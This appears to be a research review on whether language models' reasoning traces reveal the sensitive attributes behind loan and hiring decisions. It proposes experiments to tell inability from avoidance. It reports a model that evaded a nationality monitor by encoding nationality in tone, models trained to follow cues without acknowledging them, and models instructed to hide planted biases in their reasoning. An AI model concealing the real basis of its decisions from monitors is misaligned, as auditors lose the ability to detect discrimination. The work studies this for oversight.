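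In an invented example, 100 traces use net income as a reason and 100 don't. Under the rule "approve if net income is positive", 80 of the first 100 are correct and 50 of the other 100, so the correlation between using net income as a reason and being correct (φ) is 0.31. If the rule is reversed, 20 and 50 are correct, and φ is −0.31. In the experiment, the naming rate tended to rise when the correlation before training was positive and fall when it was negative. These changes were modest but consistent with the reward explanation. When no trace uses the attribute as a reason, as with nationality, φ can't be calculated and training has no such traces to reinforce.

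An accident in an earlier experiment, *MONA* (2025), the source of the loan task, provides more striking evidence. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Because the correct decision always depended on nationality, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion.

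In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and kept conveying it through tone. They think the original model was already disinclined to mention nationality, so training rarely had a mention to reward. If they are right, the traces omitted the reason both because earlier safety training had taught the model to avoid it and because the new training never taught the model to state it.

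Turpin and colleagues tested the reward explanation more directly, by first changing what a model tended to write and then planting a rule. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the cues. Before this, they had trained some copies on examples that acknowledged the influence of two cues, and trained others to ignore those cues. The table gives the naming rates for cues that did not appear in this earlier training.

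| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% |
| Learned to acknowledge two other cues | 43% | 94% |
| Learned to ignore two other cues | 4% | 1% |

After reinforcement learning, all the copies followed the cues at least 99 per cent of the time and had the same reward. Whether they named the cue depended on what they had tended to write before that training. The rise to 94 per cent also rules out a general inability to name these cues.

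One of the two cues used in the preparation was a black square, an arbitrary marker. For both cues, the unprepared copy ended up following the cue without acknowledging it in 99 per cent of its responses. No norm of fairness forbids mentioning a black square, so a model can be almost completely silent about a cue even without such a norm. But relying on a mark instead of working out the answer is a little like cheating, which might discourage a model from admitting it.

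The loan experiment had no arbitrary marker, so it can't show whether the model avoided mentioning nationality or just wasn't rewarded for mentioning it. Adding a rule about reference codes ending in K would have helped. The original model would hardly ever have cited the final letter as a reason, but no norm would have stopped it from learning to do so. If the trained model had been as silent about K as about nationality, lack of reward could have explained both. If it had often mentioned K, avoidance would have become a much more plausible explanation for its silence about nationality.

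Whether a model discloses a cue's influence also depends on the type of model. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* compared chat models with reasoning models, which are extensively trained to work through problems in writing. When a cue changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the corresponding chat model. Arditi and colleagues tested only one chat model. In the discussion, they guessed that a reasoning model would be just as silent about nationality and gender, since it probably wouldn't cite them before training either.

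### What happens when researchers freeze the trace

Silence about nationality would be less worrying if the reasoning trace had no effect on the decision. To test this, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 traces that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, and had the model make its recommendation again with the original trace. The recommendation would never change if the trace fully determined it, and would always change if only the application mattered.

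| What the researchers kept | Recommendations that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| The whole trace, with no further reasoning allowed | About 85% |
| The whole trace, with the model free to continue | 75% |
| The first half, with the model writing the rest | About 37% |

The researchers ran the second and third versions after a reader suggested letting the model continue. In one case, the model added a sentence saying the applicant's income was relatively high after all, and changed a rejection to an approval.

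The researchers concluded from the 85 per cent figure that nationality affects the recommendation mostly through the trace. The same reader thought this conclusion too strong. The reader argued that the model settles on a decision as soon as it sees the nationality, writes excuses for it, and then reads the decision back from the excuses because that is easier than finding the one word in the application that gives the nationality. The reader also expected that the model would learn to ignore the excuses with longer or more varied training. The researchers agreed that the traces store the decision, but replied that they had wanted to know what a model learns naturally in this setting. Another reader found 85 per cent surprisingly low, because many traces end by all but stating the decision, for example by saying that the applicant is likely to repay.

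A frozen trace can't show whether the model worked out its decision in writing or only recorded it there. The half-trace result is more informative. With about 150 tokens of the original argument in place, the model still reversed about 63 per cent of its recommendations, so nationality was shaping what it wrote well into the analysis.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* also tested the model when it had to give its recommendation at once. The model followed the nationality rule in 73.6 per cent of cases with the original prompt and 81.3 per cent with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. The essay concludes that the model can do without its reasoning most of the time, and gives the unfamiliar format as the reason for the drop from 99.5 per cent. But guessing would match the rule in 50 per cent of cases. If the model either applied the rule or guessed, it applied the rule in about 47 per cent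 of cases with the first prompt and 63 per cent with the second. It could therefore use nationality without writing an analysis, though much less reliably than with one.

### Sensitive words and the groups they refer to

A model's caution about nationality may depend on particular words, whereas the argument from avoidance assumes that the model treats nationality as a sensitive subject. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this dependence on wording from tests of ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

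In the game, a model judges which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour, and the model states how reliable it thinks this person is. A reliability of 0.5 means the report gives no information about the urn. The researchers varied only the description of the participant. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna at high reasoning effort, gave exactly 0.5 to Black participants 46 per cent of the time and to white participants 9 per cent of the time. When it gave a figure other than 0.5, it rated Black participants as slightly more reliable than white participants.

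The models also had to justify their ratings. The next table shows how often they cited the participant's identity when they dismissed a report. The Spanish figures come only from OpenAI's models.

| Description of the participant | Justifications that cite identity |
|---|---|
| "Black" | 65% |
| "negro" (Spanish for "Black") | 0% |
| "afrodescendiente" (Spanish for "of African descent") | 70% |
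| "Indigenous" | 3% |
| "indígena" (Spanish for "Indigenous") | 37% |

The English word "Black" led the models to mention race, but "negro", which names the same group, did not. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the models' norms apply to particular words rather than to groups.

The models never cited "Canadian" as an identity, so a rule that favours Canadians over Americans may be a weak test of avoidance, even though nationality is a protected attribute. This inference is uncertain because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is much older and smaller than the models in the game. A word can also affect a model's decisions without the model citing it. gpt-5.6-luna dismissed 67 per cent of reports from participants described as "Indigenous", more than for any other single word for race or nationality, and almost never gave identity as the reason.

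A model's claim to be impartial is no better guide than silence to what it did. gpt-5.6-luna wrote that it did not adjust for a Black professor's race, gender or profession and had no independent information about his honesty, and it gave him a rating of 0.5. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had no track record for a white participant, but gave a rating of 0.9.

### Checks that separate inability from avoidance

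If a model doesn't mention an attribute such as gender, asking for its real reason is unlikely to establish whether that attribute influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, models failed more than 90 per cent of the time to disclose the most extreme reasons inserted into their reasoning traces. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that on questions about social bias, explanations from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of safety measures as well as that of social bias.

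Researchers therefore need tests in which a model that can't identify the attribute would behave differently from one that avoids mentioning it. The studies described below tried parts of such tests, but none planted a rule about gender, race or nationality.

If a multiple-choice question offers "income", "occupation" and "nationality", a model can avoid the subject of nationality by choosing income. Researchers can prevent this by making every option equally improper, for example "I favour Canadians" and "I favour Americans". A model that can't identify the rule will then be right half the time on average, provided that the researchers plant the rule in both directions, favouring Canadians in some models and Americans in others. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time on this second question but chooses income whenever it is offered, it is probably avoiding the subject.

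Changing the answer format can affect how biased a model's answers are, as well as its willingness to answer. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models on questions about gender. Mistral 7B was the most biased when it had to choose from a list and the least biased when it answered freely. Researchers should therefore ask control models the same multiple-choice question to find the guess rate for that format.

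Researchers can ask for the rule without naming a sensitive subject, such as "Which single word in this application would reverse your recommendation if it changed?" A model that avoids mentioning nationality when asked for its reasons might still answer "Canadian." Researchers can also replace "Canadian" in the application with "citizen of Canada" or a country code, as long as swapping nationalities confirms that the model still follows the rule.

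Researchers should ask a model about identity after it has made its decision, because instructions about identity can change the decision. When Arnold and colleagues told gpt-5.6-luna to treat the participant's description as irrelevant, it dismissed 63 to 93 per cent of the reports from each group, including the group with no description.

If avoidance causes the silence, a model less inclined to refuse should name the rule more often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tried this on a related task, in which researchers inserted a concept's activation pattern into a model and tested whether it detected the insertion. They then suppressed a direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing requests. This increased the gap between correct detections and false alarms in all five models tested. The largest increase for each model ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 percentage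 points, although the average effect was negligible in one model. Suppressing a random direction of the same size mostly didn't help. Some of the models' earlier denials therefore came from something like a habit of refusal rather than missing information.

When the planted rule concerns nationality, the same treatment might only make a model more willing to talk about discrimination. Researchers therefore need to give control models the treatment too, to see whether their guess rate rises as much as the naming rate. It would also help to test a copy of the model with a planted rule about reference codes. If the treatment raises the naming rate for nationality but not for the code, that suggests the model was avoiding the subject of nationality.

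A comparison between a chat model and its base version, which has had no safety training, is harder to interpret because safety training can change what a model detects as well as what it will write. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions of Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind*. Asked directly whether they agreed with negative statements about Black people, the base model gave biased answers 49.6 per cent of the time and the chat model 8.1 per cent. But when the models had to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the chat model was more biased (91.4 per cent, against 64.1 per cent for the base model).

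The researchers looked for the cause in the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. In the word-pairing task, the chat version represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours, while the base version represented both meanings. Replacing these activations with ones from a sentence clearly about race reduced the chat model's biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Training a model not to express racial bias may therefore have made it less able to detect when race was involved. This happened only with ambiguous words, and the chat model did represent race when the task used names associated with Black or white people. A model should therefore have less difficulty recognising nationality in an application that says "Nationality: Canadian".

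A model that avoids naming a sensitive rule might come close to naming it in its intermediate layers before giving a different answer. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes earlier work in which Qwen2.5-32B denied that researchers had inserted a concept. The researchers read its intermediate layers with a logit lens, which converts activations into predictions of the next word, and found signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Researchers could use the same method on a loan model trained to decide by nationality, asking which field decides its recommendations and looking for the word "nationality". If the word becomes likely in the middle layers and then fades, while "reference code" doesn't fade in a copy trained to decide by reference code, the model is probably suppressing "nationality".

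Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of a model that contribute to its decision with the parts that contribute to its self-report. The similarity averaged 0.34 in models whose reports matched their behaviour and 0.08 in models whose reports didn't. Scores varied too much within each group to diagnose a single model with confidence. A low score would also be hard to interpret in a loan model that doesn't mention a sensitive attribute, because a model that can't identify its rule and one that gives an acceptable excuse might both produce the report separately from the decision.

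## Using realistic hiring decisions in which no rule was planted

Researchers trained the loan model to favour Canadians, but some chat models that companies could use to screen job applicants favour certain groups without anyone having planted a rule. Researchers can check whether these models' reasoning traces reveal the bias. Such experiments avoid a common doubt about planted rules, that a strong rule learned in a short burst of training may not resemble a bias from ordinary training. They also involve decisions people care about and models already in use. But nobody knows the basis of the decisions in advance, so researchers have to infer it from the decisions.

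### Matched résumés with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job applicants. They used real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest that the applicant was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

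In this simple setting, interview rates differed between groups by at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that an employer's prompt might contain, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap between Black and White applicants grew from 2 points to 11 in Mistral Small 24B, and reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all the tests, gaps reached about 12 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

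Meta's description of its culture includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have caused the preference. But when the researchers deleted these phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size.

Small changes to the task mattered more. When the three commercial models had to reason briefly before answering, the racial gap disappeared, even with Meta's details in the prompt. It returned when the models were also told to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. Because a model has no single level of bias across prompts, researchers have to compare its self-report with decisions made under the same prompt.

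Karvonen and Marks also tested an indirect cue for race by removing the names and adding a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory signalled White ones. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

A college can suggest prestige or region as well as race, so a swap of colleges can't show which of these mattered. To find out, the researchers edited the models' activations. They had a model read a separate set of invented cases, averaged its activations for Black and for White people, and took the difference between the two averages as a "race direction", u. While the model judged the résumés, they moved each activation v to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

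v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here b is the position of the midpoint. The edit greatly reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse, even though the researchers had found the direction without using any colleges. This is good evidence that the models were responding at least partly to race.

### Reasons that leave out race and gender

Karvonen and Marks then read the explanations in the conditions where the models were biased, searched them for keywords, and had GPT-4o review them. They found none that mentioned race or gender. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's race or gender, but it never acknowledged either attribute in its reasoning for these résumés and justified its decisions on neutral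 grounds.

The loan model similarly did not mention nationality, but the models here had an additional reason not to mention race. The prompt had told them not to discriminate, so a trace that cited race would have shown them breaking an instruction. The experiment can't show whether the same models would have cited race more often without that instruction.

### Searching for biases that a model doesn't mention

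Arcuschin and colleagues used prompts with no such instruction, and tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They had one language model read 30 sample applications for each task and propose attributes that might matter, from gender to writing style. Another wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in one of these attributes. A third checked the pairs, and the researchers dropped 235 of 556 attributes because the edits changed too much else. For instance, a longer résumé usually contained more achievements.

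The model under test then judged up to 2,500 pairs per attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues call an attribute an "unverbalized bias" if it meets two conditions:

- It shifts the decisions. Among the pairs in which the decision changed, significantly more changes go in one direction than in the other.
- The model seldom gives it as a reason. The attribute appears as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs in which the decision changed.

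The first condition uses McNemar's test. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the version with the attribute succeeds, and c the number in which only the other version does. Pairs with the same decision twice don't count. The test statistic is approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Because they tested dozens of attributes on each model, the researchers divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of attributes.

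In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed by a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the applicant's debt an insurmountable problem in one version and found that good credit outweighed the debt in the other. Over 2,500 pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a reason in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

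Some of the decisions changed by chance, so even a candid model would not have cited religion in all of those responses. The experiment sampled one answer per application with some randomness, so a model could change its decision even if it ignored religion. The reported effect and significance level imply that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If chance changes are equally common in both directions, they account for about 260 of the 350, and religion caused the other 90 or so, about 26 per cent. A model that cited religion in exactly those cases would still fall below the 30 per cent threshold and count as silent.

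The evidence that the model leaves an influential attribute out of its stated reasons is stronger for ethnicity. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans to applicants from ethnic minorities 6.0 percentage points more often. By the same calculation, ethnicity accounted for about 60 per cent of the decisions that changed, yet the model gave it as a reason in only 1.7 per cent of responses. In one pair of applications, the applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. The model called this income strong when the application described him as African American, but when it described him as Caucasian, the model called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud.

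### Factors that models do mention

Models do mention some of the attributes that affect their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues reported no unverbalized bias for some combinations of model and attribute. They had excluded 83 per cent of these combinations because the model cited the attribute too often, and 17 per cent because the effect was not significant.

The 83 per cent includes ordinary considerations such as seniority and years of experience, so it doesn't measure how often models name sensitive attributes. Of the 83 percentage points, 47 come from attributes that the models cited so often in their original answers that the researchers never tested whether they affected the decisions. For these, the count shows that models discuss the attribute, but not that they are right about its influence.

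The next table gives some of the effects that the researchers did measure.

| Attribute that helped the applicant | Task | Effect on success rate (points) | Responses that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living near the job | Hiring | 20.0 | 100% |
| Willingness to learn | Hiring | 18.0 | 100% |
| Good English | Hiring | 21.5 | 79% |
| Good English | Loans | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Formal writing | Loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
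| Being female | Admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |

The rows for English show that how openly a model cites an attribute can depend on the task. They also suggest that a model may cite large influences and leave out small ones, whether or not they are improper. This could explain why the model hardly mentioned gender and race, whose measured effects were small. It is also consistent with the model hardly mentioning formal writing, which is far less sensitive than race. To tell whether effect size or impropriety explains the omissions, researchers would need a sensitive and a neutral attribute with effects of the same size, which is easier to arrange by planting them.

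Models also differ in how often they discuss race. In university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast discussed whether the applicant belonged to a racial minority in 67.5 per cent of its original answers, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Grok inferred race from names and sometimes counted it in the applicant's favour because it would add diversity. In loan decisions, Grok was more likely to note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant.

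Training a model to reason at length didn't make it more likely to mention what influenced its decisions when Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a chat model built on the same base. Each had three unverbalized biases in loan decisions. Of the attributes with significant effects, the reasoning model cited 97.0 per cent often enough that they didn't count as unverbalized, and the chat model cited 97.2 per cent that often. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the artificial cues that influenced it far more often than its chat counterpart did. The Qwen comparison is less informative about sensitive attributes, because most of the attributes that influenced the loan decisions were probably matters such as debt and income.

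### The direction of a model's bias

Arcuschin and colleagues found 22 unverbalized gender effects in six models, all in favour of women, and 21 effects of race or ethnicity, all in favour of minorities. Several of these effects come from testing the same preference in the same model in different ways, so they are not 43 independent findings. In the experiments so far, a reasoning trace that admitted to marking down women or Black applicants would usually have been false, so investigators who expect models to copy familiar human prejudice may look for the wrong admission.

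*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering 29 models and 177 occupations. Each model chose between two applicants 70,800 times. The résumés stated each applicant's gender, race and disability status. Twenty of the models had undergone alignment training, which adapts a model to human norms and preferences after its initial training on ordinary text. The researchers compared these models' choices with a summary of 169 experiments in which employers received invented applications.

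| Applicants compared | Human employers | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 4% more positive responses | 13% more selections |
| Black with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The models reversed the human pattern for race, weakened it for disability and strengthened it for gender. The effect sizes are only roughly comparable, because employers responded to a single application while the models chose between two. This difference is unlikely to explain the reversal for race.

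Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten aligned models with their pre-alignment versions to isolate the effect of alignment. The advantage of women and of Black applicants was about five times as large after alignment, and the disadvantage of disabled applicants was about two and a half times as large. Part of this increase probably comes from the models choosing less randomly, because they barely responded to qualifications before alignment and gave them 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight afterward. The advantages for women and Black applicants grew somewhat more than that, so alignment seems to have strengthened these preferences in particular. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may overcorrect for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. The models in the larger comparison answered only "1" or "2", so it doesn't show how they would explain their choices.

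Other cues can reverse the direction again. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés contained no names, but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a group. Chinese and Caucasian men did best overall, while Malay and Indian women tended to come last. When the models scored each résumé separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. Some hobbies may have suggested useful skills, as membership of a robotics club might, but Chinese applicants also did best when four models judged résumés that differed only in the languages listed.

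Asking models for a short explanation before the decision didn't reliably narrow the gap between groups. When models compared two résumés, the average gap between the best and worst groups rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect varied by model. In the American experiment, brief reasoning had removed the racial gap in one setting but not in another.

Before grading a model's admission of bias, researchers need to measure the bias in the same model, with the same prompt and the same cue. Otherwise they might mark "I may disadvantage women" as correct when the model favours women. If the bias runs against the stereotype, this common answer is easier to recognise as a guess. But the training data may also describe models that overcorrect for bias, so a report that gets the direction right could be a guess too.

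### Similar justifications from people

People also give respectable reasons for biased choices. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions decisions influenced by gender or race. Participants justified their choices by exaggerating the importance of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which let them appear unbiased to themselves and others.

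Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022) summarises research on one such pattern. People tended to choose a man over the women he competed with whether he had more experience and less education or the reverse, and they gave whichever he had more of as the reason. As with the loan model's paired traces, a reader can see the bias only by comparing the two explanations.

Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that these justifications also arose naturally while participants evaluated the candidates, so they need not be excuses invented after the decision. A reasoning trace written before the decision could likewise contain a biased assessment without any attempt to deceive the reader.

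In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants also redefined what a job required to suit an applicant of the preferred gender, but the discrimination disappeared when they committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. Researchers could try the same with a model by having it set the weight of each qualification before it sees a résumé. If its later explanations depart from those weights in favour of one group, that would reveal a bias not stated in any single explanation.

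Researchers can give a copy of a model the same case without the applicant's race or gender, which they can't do with a person. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this for 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Adding race and gender changed the log odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.34 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3.85 in GPT-4.1.

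The researchers then told the models an applicant's race and gender and asked what they would have decided without knowing them. The answers were even further from those of the blinded copies, by 5.46 and 9.24. Part of Qwen's error was a general shift towards "yes". Still, a model that can't reproduce the decision it would make without race and gender is unlikely to report accurately what difference they made.

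A blinded copy can also help distinguish bias a model fails to notice from bias it knowingly accepts. When Christian and Mazor showed the models their blinded copies' answers, the models mostly adopted them. In some cases, the models rejected those answers in favour of the user's position, which the researchers regard as knowing bias.

### What researchers lose without a planted rule

The loan model nearly always followed its nationality rule, so a trace that left out nationality omitted the decisive reason. The unverbalized biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found averaged only 3.4 points. An effect of that size changes the net number of approvals by about 34 per 1,000 decisions, which could matter a great deal to the applicants. But in most of the other decisions, the attribute may not have determined the outcome, and a trace that doesn't mention it may give the main reasons correctly.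 Researchers usually can't tell which individual traces are wrong. They can reduce the problem by asking the model for each decision many times and studying the cases where the attribute changes the approval rate most.

Without a planted rule to grade a report against, researchers depend on swaps, which show that an edit matters but not how the model interprets it. QwQ-32B, for example, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it, which could reflect a preference for language skills or for an ethnic group. In a follow-up with four other models, Spanish raised the success rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. That points towards ethnicity, but each test used only 200 pairs, and Mandarin clearly helped in just one model. If a model's explanation cited Spanish as a useful skill, researchers could not confidently mark it right or wrong.

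When Grok cites an applicant's race, it may be describing a real influence or making the kind of comment it makes about most applicants. Grok discussed minority status so often that Arcuschin and colleagues excluded that attribute without testing whether it changed Grok's admissions decisions. Its mentions of race therefore can't count as accurate self-knowledge. Researchers also have no obvious copy of Grok that went through the same training without acquiring the bias, so they can't measure a guess rate as they would for a planted rule. A version from before alignment is a poor substitute because it may barely respond to the task.

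The company details in the résumé experiment could partly replace a planted rule. Mistral Small 24B showed a racial gap of 2 points without Meta's details and 11 points with them. Researchers could ask it in both settings whether race affects its decisions. If it gave the same answer each time, the answer would be too general to describe its behaviour. If it reported an influence only when Meta's details were included, that would be better evidence that it can describe its behaviour. Researchers should also give the same prompts to another model to check that Meta's details don't simply prompt talk of diversity.

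Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method for finding natural biases on biases they had planted. They gave a Gemma model secret instructions to favour or reject applicants with a certain attribute and to hide this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases and identified the direction correctly in all 34. It missed the other six because the program that checked the traces mistook other remarks for admissions. When the instructions told the model to state its bias openly, the method correctly excluded all 40. The model didn't have to discover its own rule because the prompt contained it, so this test measures how well the method detects unstated biases, not the model's self-knowledge.

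## Using both kinds of attribute in one experiment

Arcuschin and colleagues couldn't settle whether models leave race out of their explanations because citing it is improper or because its effect is small. Planted rules can help answer this question. Researchers can train copies of one model on different rules, some sensitive and some arbitrary, make every rule equally decisive, and compare what the copies disclose. No published study appears to have made this comparison, though several have done part of it.

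### Choosing the attribute for the claim

Not every study needs both kinds of attribute. The choice depends on what the researchers want to claim.

| Claim | Hidden attribute | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| A model can state a rule it has learned | A neutral attribute with a random direction, or an arbitrary marker | Self-reports |
| Reading a model's reasoning would expose discrimination | A socially salient attribute | Reasoning traces |
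| A model discloses less when the attribute is sensitive | Both kinds, in otherwise identical copies | Traces and self-reports, compared across rules |

To test whether a model knows what it learned, researchers need a rule that the model couldn't guess and has no reason to hide. The random weights that Plunkett and colleagues used meet both conditions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that success would still show only that the model can state its rule, not that it monitors how it decides.

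If a loan model rejects applicants because they are Mexican and its traces never mention this, an auditor who reads the traces to catch discrimination will miss it. This is true whether the model couldn't state the reason or avoided stating it. A study of whether such audits catch discrimination can therefore use a social attribute alone, as long as it doesn't also try to explain why the traces omit the reason.

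A claim about sensitivity does need an explanation of the silence, and so it needs a comparison with something that isn't sensitive.

### Studies that made part of the comparison

Models can fail to mention harmless influences too. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They attached a label to each text, such as a date of writing or the author's gender, and then swapped the labels. None of the models had special training for the task.

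| Model, texts and label | Change in how often it chose the first text (points) | Explanations that cite the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories, 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories, old or young author | 29 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers, 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers, Black or White author | 3 | 46% |

Citing a date violates no norm of fairness, yet Claude 3 Haiku's explanations never mentioned the date, even though it often changed the model's choice. Qwen3's explanations often cited the author's race when race had almost no effect. None of the six models' explanations mentioned gender, but gender never shifted their choices by more than about 6 points, so omitting it was largely accurate. Because the labels had such different effects on the choices, the rates at which explanations mentioned them can't show how much a label's sensitivity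 affected whether it was mentioned.

Arnold and colleagues included harmless descriptions in their urn game, such as "another participant, who is left-handed". These also made models dismiss a participant's report more often than no description did. Without the harmless descriptions, the researchers might have attributed the whole effect of a word like "Black" to race, when part of it came from describing the participant at all. Their experiment used only prompts, so the models had no learned rule to report.

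Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, show that testing a second kind of material can change a conclusion. They asked models to pair words, for example career words with a man's or a woman's name, and scored the pairings from −1 to 1, where 1 is fully stereotypical. Reasoning before answering lowered the average score from 0.49 to 0.30. To check whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general, they also tested neutral words with good or bad associations, such as "cause", which often appears next to words like "damage". Reasoning produced no corresponding reduction for these words, so its effect seems specific to social stereotypes.

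A planted-rule experiment can use the same logic. If models name a code more often than a nationality in their traces, but not when asked directly, the difference is more informative than either result alone.

### Four rules on the same loan form

In the combined experiment, every application lists an income, a date, a reference word and a nationality. Researchers set each field independently of the others, and the hidden attribute takes each of its two values in half of the applications.

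| Planted rule | The two values | Properties of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense code | Reference: Reku or Weki | Unfamiliar word, no social role |
| Date format | 14 March or 14 Mar | Familiar format, no social role |
| Invented nationality | Nationality: Reku or Weki | Unfamiliar word, social role |
| Real nationality | Nationality: Mexican or Canadian | Familiar word, social role, existing stereotypes |

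Reku and Weki are invented groups from a hiring game in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The code is now a whole word instead of a string ending in K, so that the same word can serve as a code in one copy and as a nationality in another. Any difference between those two copies comes from the word's role. Single letters can also suggest a ranking or a grade to a language model, which is why *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) named its arbitrary groups Blue and Green.

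The real pair includes Mexicans because the models in the urn game sometimes cited "Mexican" as an identity, which they never did with "Canadian".

A single nationality field can't hold both the real and the invented pair, so half of the copies that learn the code or date rule are trained on forms with real nationalities and half on forms with invented ones. When the nationality is invented, the reference field uses a different pair of invented words. These copies also serve as controls. A copy that learns the date rule from forms with real nationalities encounters "Mexican" as often as a copy that learns the nationality rule, so researchers can use its answers to measure the guess rate for nationality.

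Several other things have to be equal across the rules:

- Each rule decides every case, and researchers plant it in both directions. Half of the real-nationality copies favour Mexicans and half favour Canadians.
- The order of the fields varies at random, so that no attribute is always closest to the decision.
- All copies train on the same number of cases, and only on the decisions. Training then never rewards or penalises a stated reason, so a difference in reward can't explain why traces name one attribute more than another.
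- A copy enters the comparison only if it makes the required decision in at least 95 per cent of cases with the attribute, and in at most 5 per cent after a counterfactual swap. Researchers check this both with and without a reasoning trace, since a copy might follow the rule only when it answers at once.

Rules that look equally simple may differ in how hard they are to learn. Wang and colleagues found that the number of fields in a Pando rule didn't fully measure its complexity, and they measured how well the best single-field rule could imitate it. All four loan rules use one field, but a model may need more training to notice a shortened month than a nationality. Researchers should record how long each rule takes to learn and how many copies fail to learn it. If most date copies fail and hardly any nationality copies do, the date copies that succeed may be unusual.

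Each qualifying copy then judges 200 new applications with a reasoning trace. In separate conversations, it answers open questions about its rule and chooses between the rule and its reverse, such as "I approve Mexicans and reject Canadians" and "I approve Canadians and reject Mexicans". Because researchers planted both directions, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy for all four rules. The share of choices based on knowledge is therefore again 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy.

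A judge model scores the traces and open answers, and nationality could bias its scores. To prevent this, researchers can replace "Mexican", "Reku" and "14 Mar" with the same placeholder before giving the judge the text.

### What an invented nationality adds

A code and a real nationality differ in familiarity, role and associations, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of role. An invented nationality describes a person, as a real one does, but has no history. If copies name "Reku" when it is a code but not when it is a nationality, the difference must come from its social role.

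Wu and colleagues provide evidence that models readily treat invented groups differently. In each of 40 rounds, a model filled a job with an applicant from one of four groups and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success, whatever the group or job, but the models began to give different groups different kinds of work. On a scale from 0 (no segregation) to 2 (each group in only one kind of job), random hiring scored 0.25, human participants scored 0.84 and the leading models averaged 1.39.

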